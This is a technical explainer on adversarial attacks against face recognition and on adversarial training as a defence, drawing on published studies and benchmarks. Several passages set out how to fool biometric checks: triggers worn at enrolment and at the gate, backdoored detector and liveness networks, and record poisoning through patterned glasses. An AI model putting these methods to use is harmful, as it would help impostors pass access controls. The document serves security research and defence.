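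The column for one altered image uses the same multiplication as the earlier rule for stand-in photographs, s ≈ c × ŝ. Schubert derives the largest possible error of that product:

error ≤ √((1 − c²)(1 − ŝ²))

For the mated pair with one 15° movement, the product is 0.68 and the error is at most 0.18, so the score must lie between 0.49 and 0.86. The lower figure is the score for the ideal dodge in the worked example. For two faces that only moderately resemble the stand-in, with c at 0.7 and ŝ at 0.45, the error can be as large as 0.64. The rule therefore describes a typical outcome but guarantees very little about any single pair.

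The simplest way for an attacker to coordinate the two images is to alter the enrolment photograph first and then the probe. An attacker who supplied the enrolment photograph has a copy of it and can compute the probe against that copy. This removes the uncertainty about the other image that usually hurts an impersonator, provided that the operator still uses the same photograph and the attacker has a good enough model. Alternatively, the attacker can give both pictures the same strong feature and rely on the network to move both embeddings in the same direction. This method doesn't require knowing what the other face looks like, but the embeddings have to move further. If the embeddings of the two strangers in the example move towards a shared direction unrelated to either face, each has to turn by about 35° to reach the threshold, compared with about 9° if they move straight towards each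 other.

### Can two dodging attacks cancel each other out?

A dodger who alters both photographs in the same direction can make them more likely to match. In the table, altering one photograph of a mated pair by 60° lowers the score from 0.70 to 0.35, just below the threshold. Altering the other photograph by the same angle in the same direction then raises the score to 0.93, well above where it started.

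The two directions don't have to match exactly. When both embeddings turn by the same angle, the formula gives a higher score if w is greater than s, meaning that the two movements are more similar than the original photographs were. At 60°, a w of 0.25 is enough to bring the pair back above the threshold.

The strongest possible dodging attack has the same weakness. *ReFace* (2022), a method for generating perturbations in real time, aims to push an altered image's embedding to the opposite side of the sphere, which is ideal against an unaltered photograph. But if the embeddings of two photographs of one person both reach the points opposite their originals, the angle between them is unchanged, and the photographs match as well as before.

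Both images could easily be altered when people use privacy tools, because a stranger who wants to identify them may start from one of their altered photographs instead of taking a new one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Protego* with a face search engine. They chose 20 celebrities as users of the tool, put most of their photographs into a database with tens of thousands of pictures of other people, and used the rest as queries. For a person with K photographs in the database, the search returned the K most similar pictures. The researchers measured recall, the share of these pictures that showed the right person.

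Protego learns one pattern for each user and warps it to fit the pose and expression in each photograph. The pattern could change each pixel by at most about 16 brightness levels. It was computed using nine recognition models, which did not include the search engine's model.

| Photographs altered | Recall, FaceScrub | Recall, LFW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.68% | 70.09% |
| Only the queries, or only the database | at most 1.05% | at most 2.22% |
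| Both | 18.09% | 20.00% |
| Both, without the term that spreads the embeddings | 78.52% | – |

The last row shows the cancellation. Without a safeguard, altering both sides made people easier to find than altering nothing. The safeguard is an extra term in the training objective that rewards the pattern for scattering a user's altered photographs. It uses the determinant of a table of their scores against each other. For two photographs that score g, the determinant is

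1 − g²

It is zero if their embeddings coincide and largest if they are at right angles. Training therefore keeps the embeddings of altered photographs away from each other as well as from those of the originals.

The safeguard works only partly. On FaceScrub, recall is still at least 17 times as high with both sides altered as with one. One of the celebrities has 92 photographs in that database, so a recall of 18% would return about 17 of them, which is plenty for someone trying to identify a person. Results depended on the recognition model. With patterns computed on three models, recall with both sides altered fell from 98% to 34% on one unfamiliar model and from 82% to 20% on another. Three-quarters of each user's stored photographs were also used to train their pattern, which may make the results look better than they otherwise would.

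Wang and colleagues compare only two methods, OPOM and Chameleon, though they say that all existing methods share the weakness. Chameleon comes from *Personalized Privacy Protection Mask Against Unauthorized Facial Recognition* (Chow, Hu and colleagues, 2024). When the search engine filtered, compressed or resized the altered pictures, recall with both sides altered was 33% to 45% for OPOM and 49% to 63% for Chameleon. Both methods give each person a single reusable pattern, so a shared direction is likely. LowKey computes a new change for every photograph, so its directions may agree less, but the comparison doesn't test whether they agree little enough to stop two altered photographs from matching.

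### One disguise at enrolment and at the gate

An impersonator needs a shared direction. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack called FIBA that uses one. An insider, such as a student whose university has face recognition at its doors, registers while wearing a specially computed patch on the face, called the trigger. Anybody who later wears the same trigger can pass as the insider.

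The attacker alters both images in the comparison, which show different people. According to Chen and colleagues, the attack works because recognition models rely on a small part of the face to tell two people apart. A trigger that covers that part supplies most of what the network compares. The researchers computed the trigger on substitute models and made it independent of the wearer's face.

Using a trigger avoids the limit on midpoint pictures, which match each person less well as more people are added. Chen and colleagues report that UniID, an earlier midpoint attack, has a success rate close to zero with ten attackers. With a trigger, the tenth attacker is as likely to succeed as the first, because the enrolled picture doesn't need to include any of their faces.

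Chen and colleagues tested FIBA on six recognition models, five commercial services and three devices, and reported success rates of up to 100%, including on devices that check for a live face. That figure is the best result from many settings, so it is a poor guide to the typical success rate. The attack also requires that enrolment is unsupervised or that the supervisor accepts a photograph with something stuck to the face.

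An operator would see little sign of the attack in the ordinary error rates. In the simple formula, a shared movement of 35° is enough for two strangers to match when both wear the trigger. Without the trigger, the insider would still score about 0.57 against the altered enrolment image, so the door would open as usual, while a stranger would score close to zero. Only the FMR for people who wear the trigger rises. Real triggers will not follow this geometry exactly, and a stronger trigger could lock the insider out when they aren't wearing it.

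Chen and colleagues cite their survey of 80 volunteers as evidence that face recognition is fragile even without an attacker. Of the 73 who had used it, 35 said a system had mistaken them for somebody else at least once, and 59 said one had failed to recognise them. These figures count people who reported any such error, not how often errors occur. Someone who unlocks a phone 1,000 times at an FNMR of 0.2% has about an 86% chance of at least one failure. Repeated use less easily explains the number of mistaken identities, but that number relies on people's memories.

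### When the model itself has a backdoor

A trigger is more powerful if the attacker has also tampered with the network. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a network learns in training and shows only when a particular pattern appears in the image. Chen and colleagues call FIBA a backdoor too, although it alters the enrolment record and leaves the network unchanged.

*SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025, revised January 2026) tested backdoors in complete face recognition systems. Each system used one network to find the face, one to check that it was live and one to compute the embedding. The attacker corrupts one of these networks, in most scenarios by adding altered pictures to its training data. An insider then enrols with the trigger that activates the backdoor, and an attacker shows the same trigger at the gate.

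A backdoor in the embedding network maps every face that carries the trigger to the same reserved region of the embedding space. Attacks through the face detector and the liveness check are less obvious. A corrupted detector can report the positions of the eyes and mouth rotated by 30 degrees. The alignment step then rotates the face incorrectly, and the uncorrupted embedding network receives an image unlike those it was built for. If this happens both at enrolment and at the gate, two different people may end up with similar embeddings. Another kind of corrupted detector identifies the trigger pattern itself as a face. A corrupted liveness check accepts a printed photograph or a replayed video.

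Le Roux and colleagues conclude from 20 system configurations and 15 attack scenarios that one corrupted network is enough to compromise a whole system, and that the embedding network is not always the best one to attack. An operator who tests only the embedding network could therefore miss a backdoor in another network. Ordinary accuracy tests would probably miss it too, since a well-made backdoor does not change the results for unaltered images. The study covers only impersonation, so it does not show whether a backdoor could prevent people from matching their own records.

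Buying a recognition model from a trustworthy supplier reduces the risk of a backdoor, because to plant one an attacker needs access to training data or to a model before the operator installs it. The operator still faces the risk of FIBA, which Le Roux and colleagues test as an attack on clean networks.

### Poisoning a record through accepted probes

Some systems add accepted probes to a person's enrolment record so that it keeps up with ageing, beards and new glasses. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) cites Apple's Face ID as an example from the time. An altered probe that passes the threshold becomes part of the enrolment data for the next comparison, so an attacker can alter the record without being present at enrolment.

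The attacker wears coloured glasses with a computed pattern. The first pair makes the network match the attacker to the victim, so the system accepts the image and stores it. Later pairs move the record's embedding step by step towards the attacker's own face, until the attacker can be accepted without glasses. The last comparison is therefore between a poisoned record and an unaltered probe.

Lovisotto and colleagues simulated the attack on 1,000 pairs of attacker and victim, drawing the glasses onto photographs digitally. Each record started with ten genuine images. An attack succeeded if the system then accepted at least half of the attacker's photographs without glasses. The attacker knew the network but had only one photograph of the victim, which was not in the record. The ranges below cover three networks, in systems that give old and new images equal weight.

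| How the system compares a probe with the record | After 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the average of all stored images | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| With the closest stored image | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| With a boundary learned from the stored images (a support vector machine) | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

The second row is so much worse because a single stored image that resembles both people can be enough to let the attacker in. In the worked example, the attacker and the victim are 87.1° apart and the threshold is 68.9°. Like the morphs that an applicant might submit for a passport, an altered probe halfway between them is within 44° of both. The system accepts it as the victim, stores it, and then accepts the attacker's bare face because it resembles the stored image. If the system uses an average of the stored images instead, the attacker needs many altered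 images, because one new image among eleven has little weight.

During the attack, the FNMR for the victim and the FMR for everyone else barely changed, so monitoring those rates would not have revealed it. This result depends on how the system stores images. Lovisotto and colleagues contrast it with earlier work in which the record started with five images and the system discarded the oldest as new ones arrived. In that work, the victim's FNMR rose above 40% after five poisoned images and above 90% after ten, so the attack can also lock the victim out.

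The attack transferred poorly. When the attacker computed the glasses on a different network from the system's, success after ten attempts ranged from 5% to 30%, and most failures happened because the system never accepted the first altered probes. The thresholds were also fairly lenient, set where the false accept and false reject rates were equal, at 0.9% to 3.0%. A stricter threshold would make it harder to get those first probes accepted.

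Poisoned images tend to pull the record in one direction, whereas a person's genuine changes are more varied. Lovisotto and colleagues used this difference to build a detector that compares the directions of consecutive updates. It caught more than 99% of attacks by the second poisoned image. At the threshold where its false-alarm and miss rates were equal, it misjudged about 5% to 8% of updates overall, but 11% to 15% when the genuine updates showed the person in glasses or sunglasses. Because the detector needs two images, it can act too late in a system that uses the closest stored image, where one attempt was enough against 38% to 61% of victims.

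### Has anyone measured all four cases?

Apparently no published experiment reports both the FMR and the FNMR of one system under all four conditions: neither image altered, only the probe altered, only the enrolment image altered, and both altered. Most attack studies leave one image unaltered. Yang and colleagues compare each altered image with an unaltered reference, as do Parlayıcı and colleagues in their tests of privacy tools. *ReFace* alters one image in each verification pair, and in its searches it alters the probes but not the gallery. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) covers both impersonation and dodging but replaces only one image in each pair.

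Wang and colleagues come closest to answering this question, since they altered the queries, the database and both. But they measured recall, which depends on rank rather than on a threshold. An altered photograph can be the best match in a database and still score too low to be accepted, so their recall figure of 18.09% can't be converted into an FNMR. They also didn't test impersonation, so they report no FMR.

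*FaceAnonyMixer* (2025) uses a more suitable measure, an FNMR with both images altered. Its method replaces a face with a generated one that depends on a secret key, and the measure is how often two versions of the same face, made with different keys, fail to match at several fixed FMRs. But replacing the whole face to make the two versions unlinkable is a different task from adding two faint perturbations to a photograph.

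FIBA and the backdoor study alter both images, but only for impersonation, and with visible triggers or corrupted networks. No published study therefore answers the most basic question, which is how much the FMR and the FNMR rise if an attacker splits a fixed perturbation budget between two images instead of using it all on one. Under the bound, the two strategies could do equally well if the movement is proportional to the budget and perfectly coordinated. The formula for uncoordinated movement suggests that splitting the budget could just as easily waste it.

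Success rates alone might not show how much altering the second image adds. If dodging with one altered image already succeeds 99% of the time, altering the other can add at most one percentage point, however far it moves the comparison score. Parlayıcı and colleagues had this problem when comparing two kinds of preprocessing. Across a range of budgets, the gap in success rates varied by a factor of 8.2, while the gap in comparison scores varied by a factor of only 1.34. A test of all four cases would need to report the scores as well as the two error rates, and to include budgets small enough for an attack on one image to fail fairly often.

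## How is a face recognition model trained on adversarial images?

In adversarial training, a developer repeatedly alters images to fool the model during training, and trains the model on them with the correct labels. The method comes from image classification, where a network sorts pictures into fixed categories. A face recognition model must compare images of people it has never seen, so the developer must also decide which image in a comparison to attack. Most methods alter only one, which may leave the model poorly prepared for an attacker who alters both.

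### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for the weights W, the network's adjustable numbers, that make its average loss as small as possible. The loss L is a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the correct answer. Adversarial training instead minimises the average loss on the worst alteration δ of each image x within the perturbation budget ε:

min over W of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(W; x + δ, y) ]

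Here y is the correct label and E is the average over the training images. The attacker tries to reach the inner maximum, while the developer tries to reach the outer minimum.

Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with an attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD). The loss that an attack finds can be lower than the true maximum but never higher, so a model with a low training loss may still fail against a stronger attack.

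One training step has four parts:

1. The software draws a small batch of images from the training set.
2. It holds the weights fixed and attacks the images to raise the loss.
3. It holds the altered images fixed and calculates how the loss would change with each weight.
4. It moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The next batch needs new attacks because the weights have changed. Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with a K-step attack takes about K + 1 times as long. Kilany and Mahfouz list this extra time as a drawback, along with the method's weakness against types of attack not included in training.

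Training takes less computation if each adversarial image is made in a single step instead of the several that PGD uses. Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, trained models this way on photographs of birds, cars and products, starting each attack from a random point within the budget, and the models also became more resistant to PGD. But when Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) replaced PGD with a single step in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, their best model's robustness score on pictures of clothing fell from 67.7 to 20.3 out of 100.

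The size of the allowed change probably explains much of the difference, because a single large step is less reliable than a small one. Panum and colleagues allowed each colour value to change by about 2.6 brightness levels, while Zhou and colleagues allowed 77 on the clothing pictures. On product photographs, with a limit of 8, the score fell only from 50.8 to 40.5.

### Why is face recognition different from ordinary classification?

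Many face models are first trained as classifiers, with a final layer that has one output for each person in the training set. There can be 85,000 or more. Developers then discard that layer and keep the embedding, because the people at a border gate or office door were not in the training set.

An attack on the classifier is therefore a poor match for a real attack. It looks for an alteration that makes the network confuse one training identity with another, but a real attacker needs to move the score between two faces the network wasn't trained on across a threshold. Zhong and Deng (2019), in *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization*, also doubt that standard adversarial training suits a problem that may have millions of training identities.

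The alternative is to train on comparisons directly. A common choice is the triplet loss, which uses an anchor image a, a positive p showing the same person, and a negative n showing somebody else. If d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a chosen margin, then

L = max(0, m + d(a, p) − d(a, n))

The loss is zero when the stranger's photograph is at least m further from the anchor than the matching photograph is. Because the loss depends on three images, the formula with a single δ no longer specifies the attack. Panum and colleagues consider this dependence the main difficulty in adversarial training for embeddings.

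### Which image should the training attack alter?

The simplest option is to keep the identity classifier and generate adversarial images that raise its loss. This needs few changes to existing training software, but it protects the embedding only indirectly, through a layer the finished system does not use.

A second option is to push one image's embedding as far as possible from where it started, by maximising d(x + δ, x). This attack needs neither a second photograph nor a label. It covers dodging and impersonation together, since both require the embedding to move. Panum and colleagues describe a version that adds this distance to the ordinary loss as a penalty, with a weight λ:

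min over W of E [ L + λ · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of d(x + δ, x) ]

Attacking one member of a pair or triplet is closer to what a real attacker does. Panum and colleagues altered only the positive in their experiments. They left the negatives alone because training can become unstable when negatives come too close to the anchor. Their models therefore learned from alterations that separate two matching images, as dodging attacks do.

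The strongest option is to alter several members of a triplet at once. Altering all three is feasible, but it makes the training attack much stronger, which can ruin the model. Panum and colleagues also wrote down an objective that alters every image in the training set at once, but rejected it as impractical because training software processes images in small batches.

### Ranking attacks on the probe and the stored image

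Zhou and colleagues studied several of these options for image search, where a system sorts stored images by their distance from a query image. This closely resembles searching an enrolment database, though they did not test faces. Their query attack alters the query image, which corresponds to the probe, and their candidate attack alters a stored image, which corresponds to the enrolment image.

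To raise an altered candidate c′ in the results for a set of queries q, the attacker uses PGD to minimise

Σ over q, Σ over x of max(0, d(q, c′) − d(q, x))

where x runs over the images in the database. Each term is zero once c′ ranks ahead of x for that query. Swapping the two distances gives an attack that lowers the candidate's rank. The query attack has the same form, with an altered query q′ and a set of chosen candidates.

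On product photographs, with a budget of 8 and one query, the candidate attack moved a randomly chosen image from the middle of the results to the top 0.1%. It also moved a candidate that started near the top down to the bottom 1%. Raising an image's rank for several queries at once is harder. On handwritten digits, with a budget of 77, the altered image reached the top 3.3% on average for one query but only the top 15.9% for ten. Zhou and colleagues say this is partly because one embedding cannot be close to several queries that are far apart. The same limit applies to an enrolment photograph meant to match several people.

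An attack can change a record's rank without causing a false match or a false non-match. Moving the right record from first place to ninth hides it from an investigator who reviews the top eight candidates, but the same attack might have no effect at a passport gate, which makes a single comparison.

### What is embedding collapse?

When Zhou and colleagues adapted standard adversarial training to ranking, the model collapsed, giving every image nearly the same embedding. In a face recognition system, this would make the similarity score of every pair of images close to 1. The false non-match rate would be zero and the false match rate 100%, and no threshold could separate images of the same person from images of different people.

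The triplet loss shows why a network might learn to give every image the same embedding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the margin is 0.2, the matching photograph is 0.8 from the anchor and a stranger's photograph is 1.4 away, so the loss is zero. A strong attack then moves the matching photograph out to 1.3 and the stranger's in to 0.6, which raises the loss to 0.2 + 1.3 − 0.6 = 0.9. If every image had the same embedding, both distances would be zero and the loss would be only 0.2, whatever the attacker did. Training that fails to make the network resist the attack can therefore still lower the loss by making the network worse at telling people apart.

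A model can also shrink its embedding space without collapsing completely. Zhou and colleagues tested a defence that directly penalises the movement of each embedding. On pictures of clothing, the largest movement they could cause was 0.022, on a sphere where the greatest possible distance is 2. But when they attacked images to make each resemble a randomly chosen one, the average similarity score was 0.964. The attack could barely move the embeddings, so random pairs must have scored about 0.96 beforehand. Zhou and colleagues suspected shrinkage in general terms, and these two figures support them. Small movements are therefore a good sign only if the embeddings of different people remain far apart.

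### How does the anti-collapse defence work?

In their first defence, Zhou and colleagues moved the embeddings of all three images in each triplet as far as possible from their starting points and trained on the result. This avoided collapse, but it made training slow and reduced accuracy. The embeddings moved in arbitrary directions, so a weight update could pull a negative towards the wrong group. The movement could also turn a difficult triplet into an easy one with zero loss, from which the network learns nothing. Two dodging alterations can cancel each other out in the same way.

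Leaving the query unaltered gave the updates a stable reference point and improved the results. Their final defence, the anti-collapse triplet, keeps this change and uses a different attack. It alters the positive and the negative together to bring their embeddings as close to each other as possible:

minimise ‖f(p + δₚ) − f(n + δₙ)‖, subject to ‖δₚ‖ ≤ ε and ‖δₙ‖ ≤ ε

The network then trains on the ordinary triplet loss with the clean query and the two altered images, p′ and n′. By the triangle inequality, d(q, p′) − d(q, n′) is never larger than d(p′, n′), so

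L ≤ m + d(p′, n′)

The attack makes d(p′, n′) small, so it also limits how large the loss can become. If the attack reduces this distance to zero, the loss is exactly m, as in a collapsed model. Collapsing would therefore do little to reduce the loss, while separating the two images in the right direction can bring it below m.

This defence deliberately uses a weaker attack to keep training stable. Because that attack does not maximise the loss, the defence no longer solves the original min-max problem. On the clothing pictures, its embeddings moved by up to 0.45, about twenty times as far as the shrunken model's, but an altered image scored only 0.216 against a random target.

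### An early method for faces

Zhong and Deng designed their method, margin-based triplet embedding regularisation (MTER), for networks that need to compare faces as well as classify training identities. In each pass through the training data, the software randomly assigns half of the people to be attackers and the other half to be targets. It then pairs an attacker's photograph x with a target's photograph t and alters x so that its embedding moves towards that of t. The attack changes each colour value by one brightness level at a time. With a budget of 10, the method's rule for the number of steps gives about twelve. (The printed update formula has a plus sign where the stated objective needs a minus; followed literally, it would move the image away from the target.)

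The training then adds a penalty to the usual ArcFace loss. With x′ for the altered photograph and D for the squared distance between embeddings, the penalty is the average of

max(0, m + D(x′, x) − D(x′, t))

Since D equals 2 − 2s, where s is the comparison score, the penalty is zero when

s(x′, x) − s(x′, t) ≥ m ÷ 2

Zhong and Deng used margins of 0.2, 1.2 and 1.4 for three collections of training photographs. A margin of 1.4 requires the altered photograph to score at least 0.7 higher against its own original than against the target. Its score against the target can then be at most 0.3, which is below the ArcFace threshold of 0.36 that Deb and colleagues used. With a margin of 0.2, the score against the target can be as high as 0.9, so meeting the condition would not by itself prevent a match. Even the 1.4 margin guarantees its limit only for the training images, and only if the penalty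 reaches zero.

Applying the method to an existing model takes fairly little extra training. Zhong and Deng started from trained ArcFace models and usually needed no more than three further passes through the data. Their attacks always alter one image to make it match another person. The penalty also keeps the altered image close to its own original, which should help against dodging, but the training includes no dodging attacks.

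### StyleAT, a recipe from 2026

In *STYLEAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) train models to resist semantic attacks, which change visible features such as age, lighting or pose instead of adding faint noise. They focus mainly on dodging. They start with a ResNet and a RepVGG already trained for face recognition, and train them further on 52,269 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same person.

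To edit a photograph, they use StyleGAN3, a network that generates a picture from a list of numbers called a latent code. They first search for the code that reproduces the photograph, then adjust the generator so it can edit that face without losing the person's identity. The attack then changes the code slightly to lower the comparison score. It includes the cropping and alignment steps, so the change works on the image the recognition model receives. A latent budget limits the length of the change to the code, much as ε limits changes to pixels.

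At each training step, the software calculates three triplet losses. Each uses a different anchor, but the positive is always the unaltered second photograph of the same person.

| Objective | Anchor | What the attack lowers | Attack | Weight, ResNet | Weight, RepVGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | Original photograph | – | None | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Resistance to semantic edits | Edited photograph | Score against the original photograph | 3 steps, latent budget 3 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
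| Resistance to faint noise | Edited photograph with added noise | Score against the second photograph | 2 PGD steps, ε = 24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The total loss is the weighted sum of the three losses. After altering the images, the software selects the most similar face of another person in the batch as the negative for each anchor. A batch holds 32 pairs, so the negative is the closest match among at most 31 other people. A system with a false match rate of one in a million has to reject much closer lookalikes.

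Shapira and colleagues include the third objective because DiffPrivate, a semantic attack by other researchers, appears to combine visible edits with faint noise. A model trained only on semantic edits might remain vulnerable to the noise. They therefore add faint noise to the edited photograph, so the network learns from both changes at once.

Both attacks used in training are weaker than they could be. The semantic attack takes 3 steps in training and 30 in testing. On an undefended ResNet, 3 steps made 49% of mated pairs fail and 30 steps made 60% fail, so 3 steps are enough for most of the effect. The PGD attack starts from a random point and takes only two steps of 12 brightness levels, so some colour values cannot reach the edge of the budget, as in the Turku thesis.

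The latent budget of 3 is large. In a survey of 181 people, participants recognised only 33% of mated pairs as the same person after edits of this size, compared with about 85% without edits. The network is therefore trained to match many pairs of faces that people would judge to be different people. This may help it withstand milder edits, but could also make it worse at distinguishing people who look alike.

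The paper describes the semantic attack in two ways. In the main text, the attack lowers the score between the edited photograph and the person's enrolled photograph, whereas in the pseudocode, as in the table, it lowers the score between the edited photograph and its original. The second version targets how far a single embedding moves, which is closer to the penalty Panum and colleagues describe.

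### What does the training cost?

Each StyleAT training run took about four days on eight Nvidia RTX A5000 graphics cards, or 32 GPU-days. Finding the latent codes and adjusting the generator took another nine GPU-days, but Shapira and colleagues had to do this only once for the whole training set. They repeated the main training several times to choose the settings, so the full project used considerably more computing time. The finished model takes no longer to compare two faces than the original.

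A slower attack would have made the project impractical. DiffPrivate takes about 79 seconds per image on a similar GPU, so using it on one photograph from every pair in all eight passes through the data would take about 380 GPU-days, not counting the time to train the recognition model. The full 30-step version of Shapira and colleagues' own attack takes about 8 seconds per image, which would still add about 40 GPU-days.

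### What happens when the model meets two altered images?

How well training on attacks that alter one image protects against attacks that alter both depends on what the training limits. If it prevents any permitted alteration from turning an embedding by more than 10°, then by the two-image bound, altering both images can change the angle between their embeddings by at most 20°. Training on attacks against a single embedding is meant to impose this kind of limit but cannot guarantee one.

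Training on a pair or triplet loss may stop too early. In the earlier worked example, the mated pair still matched after one movement of 15° but not after two, so a model whose embeddings can be moved that far would pass a test that attacks one image of this pair but fail a test that attacks both.

Training with the triplet loss on one altered image also gives some protection when a second image is altered, but only up to the margin. Suppose training has made the altered anchor closer to the matching photograph than to the stranger by 0.2. An attacker who also alters the matching photograph can reverse that order only by moving its embedding more than 0.2, or about 11.5°. Training with only one altered image gives no guarantee against larger movements.

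Each method leaves a different case uncovered. MTER trains against a single altered photograph that approaches another person, so it doesn't cover an enrolment image and a probe that move towards each other. StyleAT always compares its altered anchor with a clean positive. The anti-collapse triplet comes closer to covering coordinated impersonation, because its attack moves the images of two different people towards each other. But its loss then compares each altered image with a clean query, and the training never includes two altered images of the same person.

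A developer who wanted to train directly for two altered images could use

min over W of E [ max over ‖δ₁‖ ≤ ε₁, ‖δ₂‖ ≤ ε₂ of L(W; x₁ + δ₁, x₂ + δ₂, y) ]

where y records whether the two images show the same person. The attack would have to compute both changes together to coordinate them. Each attack step would process two images instead of one, roughly doubling the cost of the attack. For StyleAT, the developer would also need latent codes and generator adjustments for the second photograph in every pair, another nine GPU-days or so. The stronger attack would make collapse more likely, so the developer might have to start with small budgets and raise them gradually.

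## How far does adversarial training lower the error rates under attack, and at what cost?

Adversarial training makes attacks harder, sometimes much harder, but error rates under attack stay high once the attacker can make fairly large perturbations. The loss of ordinary accuracy ranges from unmeasurably small to severe. In a 2020 benchmark, dodging attackers needed perturbations roughly six to ten times as large to succeed half of the time against adversarially trained models as against ordinary ones. At a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, however, the adversarially trained models must have failed on at least 17% of unaltered mated pairs. On one collection of photographs, a 2026 method roughly halved the false non-match rate (FNMR) under moderate attack with no visible loss of accuracy, though the test was too small to detect a modest loss.

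### What makes a comparison fair?

Adversarial training changes the embeddings, so the old threshold no longer gives the same FMR. A tester has to set the threshold again, using unaltered non-mated pairs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training lowers the scores of all pairs, and the threshold that gives an FMR of 0.1% drops from 0.36 to 0.25. Keeping the threshold at 0.36 would then push the FMR below 0.1% and reject more mated pairs than 0.25 would.

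| Error rate | Undefended model, T = 0.36 | Trained model, old T = 0.36 | Trained model, new T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMR, unaltered images | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| FNMR, unaltered images | 2% | 20% | 5% |
| FMR under impersonation | 40% | 5% | 30% |
| FNMR under dodging | 70% | 60% | 35% |

With the old threshold, adversarial training seems to cut successful impersonation from 40% to 5%. Most of that drop comes from the threshold itself, which is far too strict after training and makes the system reject one honest attempt in five. With the new threshold, the gain against impersonation is much smaller, but there is a large gain against dodging that the old threshold mostly hid.

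If training instead moves the embeddings closer together, dodging looks almost impossible at the old threshold, but strangers begin to match each other.

An operator can reduce impersonation without adversarial training by raising the undefended model's threshold, although this increases the FNMR. Adversarial training is worthwhile only if it stops more attacks at the same FNMR.

The attacker must also compute the attack against the trained model itself, because otherwise the test only measures how well the attack transfers. Shapira and colleagues attacked their RepVGG network with the semantic attack DiffPrivate, at the largest budget they tested. Before adversarial training, 62% of mated pairs failed to match. After training, 11% failed when the attacker computed the edits on the original network, and 50% failed when the attacker computed them on the trained network. A test that used only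 the first set of edits would have greatly overstated the benefit of training.

### What did the RobFR benchmark find?

Yang and colleagues tested six adversarially trained models in 2020. During training, they altered each image with nine projected gradient descent (PGD) steps and a budget of 8 brightness levels. They then attacked one image in each pair from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW).

The last two columns of the table give the median, across pairs, of the smallest budget at which a many-step attack similar to PGD succeeded. At the median budget, the attack succeeds on half of the pairs, so the FNMR under dodging or the FMR under impersonation is 50%. The third column is calculated from the second.

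| Model | Correct on unaltered pairs | Lowest possible FNMR at an FMR of 0.1% | Median budget, dodging | Median budget, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 undefended models | 98.2–99.7% | 0.5–3.5% | 1.1–1.8 | 0.8–1.4 |
| PGD-AT | 91.3% | 17.3% | 10.3 | 10.2 |
| TRADES | 91.0% | 17.9% | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| SphereFace-AT | 88.9% | 22.1% | 9.9 | 12.7 |
| ArcFace-AT | 87.7% | 24.5% | 9.9 | 11.4 |
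| CosFace-AT | 86.2% | 27.5% | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| AM-Softmax-AT | 85.0% | 29.9% | 9.9 | 10.6 |

The calculation works because LFW has as many mated as non-mated pairs, so the share of wrong answers is the average of the two error rates. Since Yang and colleagues' thresholds give the most correct answers, no other threshold can give a smaller total:

FMR(T) + FNMR(T) ≥ 2 × (1 − accuracy)

For PGD-AT, the false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate add up to at least 17.4%. If an operator sets the FMR to 0.1%, the model will therefore reject at least 17.3% of mated pairs. These figures are approximate, because testers usually choose the threshold on one part of LFW and measure accuracy on another. Even so, a border gate using this model would turn away about one honest traveller in six, and possibly many more.

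Adversarial training worked against the attack used in training. At a budget of 8, the budget used in training, fewer than half of the attacks succeeded against any of the six trained models, while every undefended model failed half of the time at a budget below 2. Adversarial training also beat the three defences in the benchmark that transform the input image. Those defences kept accuracy above 99%, but the same dodging attack succeeded against them half of the time at budgets of 2.0 to 4.6.

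The thresholds were lenient, however. At stricter ones, impersonators would need larger budgets than the table shows and dodgers would need smaller ones.

PGD-AT and TRADES used ordinary classification losses, while the other four models used losses designed for face recognition. The specialised losses lowered accuracy further and did not improve resistance to dodging, although SphereFace-AT and ArcFace-AT resisted impersonation somewhat better. These losses produce some of the most accurate face models in ordinary training, but that advantage evidently did not carry over to adversarial training.

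Measured resistance also depends on the attack used. When Yang and colleagues used a single-step attack, PGD-AT's median budget for dodging was 12.9, compared with 10.3 under a stronger attack. Testing with only the weaker attack would have overstated the model's resistance by a quarter.

### Does training against one attack protect against another?

Adversarial training usually gives only partial protection against attacks it did not include. All six models were trained under the ℓ∞ limit, but Yang and colleagues also attacked them under the ℓ2 norm. The median root-mean-square change needed for dodging was 0.54 to 0.85 brightness levels for undefended models and 1.43 to 2.38 for trained ones. Training therefore multiplied the change needed by about two to four, compared with six to ten under the ℓ∞ limit.

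The gap is wider for objects that an attacker could wear. In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) retrained five face recognition systems with DOA, a method that places a rectangle filled with an adversarial pattern on each training photograph. An earlier study had found that DOA protected one system well against patterned glasses.

Tong and colleagues then tested three kinds of dodging attack:

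- patterned glasses frames
- stickers on the forehead and cheeks, covering about 20% of the image
- a face mask printed with a coarse grid of colours

The attacker could choose any colours within the area of the glasses, stickers or mask. Before retraining, all three attacks succeeded at least 94% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the system. After retraining, the system built on VGGFace identified more than 70% of people wearing glasses or stickers, but masks still fooled four of the five systems more than 70% of the time. Retraining cut the success rate of mask attacks on the fifth system, FaceNet, from 100% to 24%, but it remained much more vulnerable to glasses and stickers.

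Training on photographs with an adversarial rectangle added does not protect every network against a mask across the lower face. The mask is also a practical attack, because many people can use the same pattern. Tong and colleagues computed one pattern for 20 people to share, and it still worked 56% to 91% of the time against the five systems before retraining.

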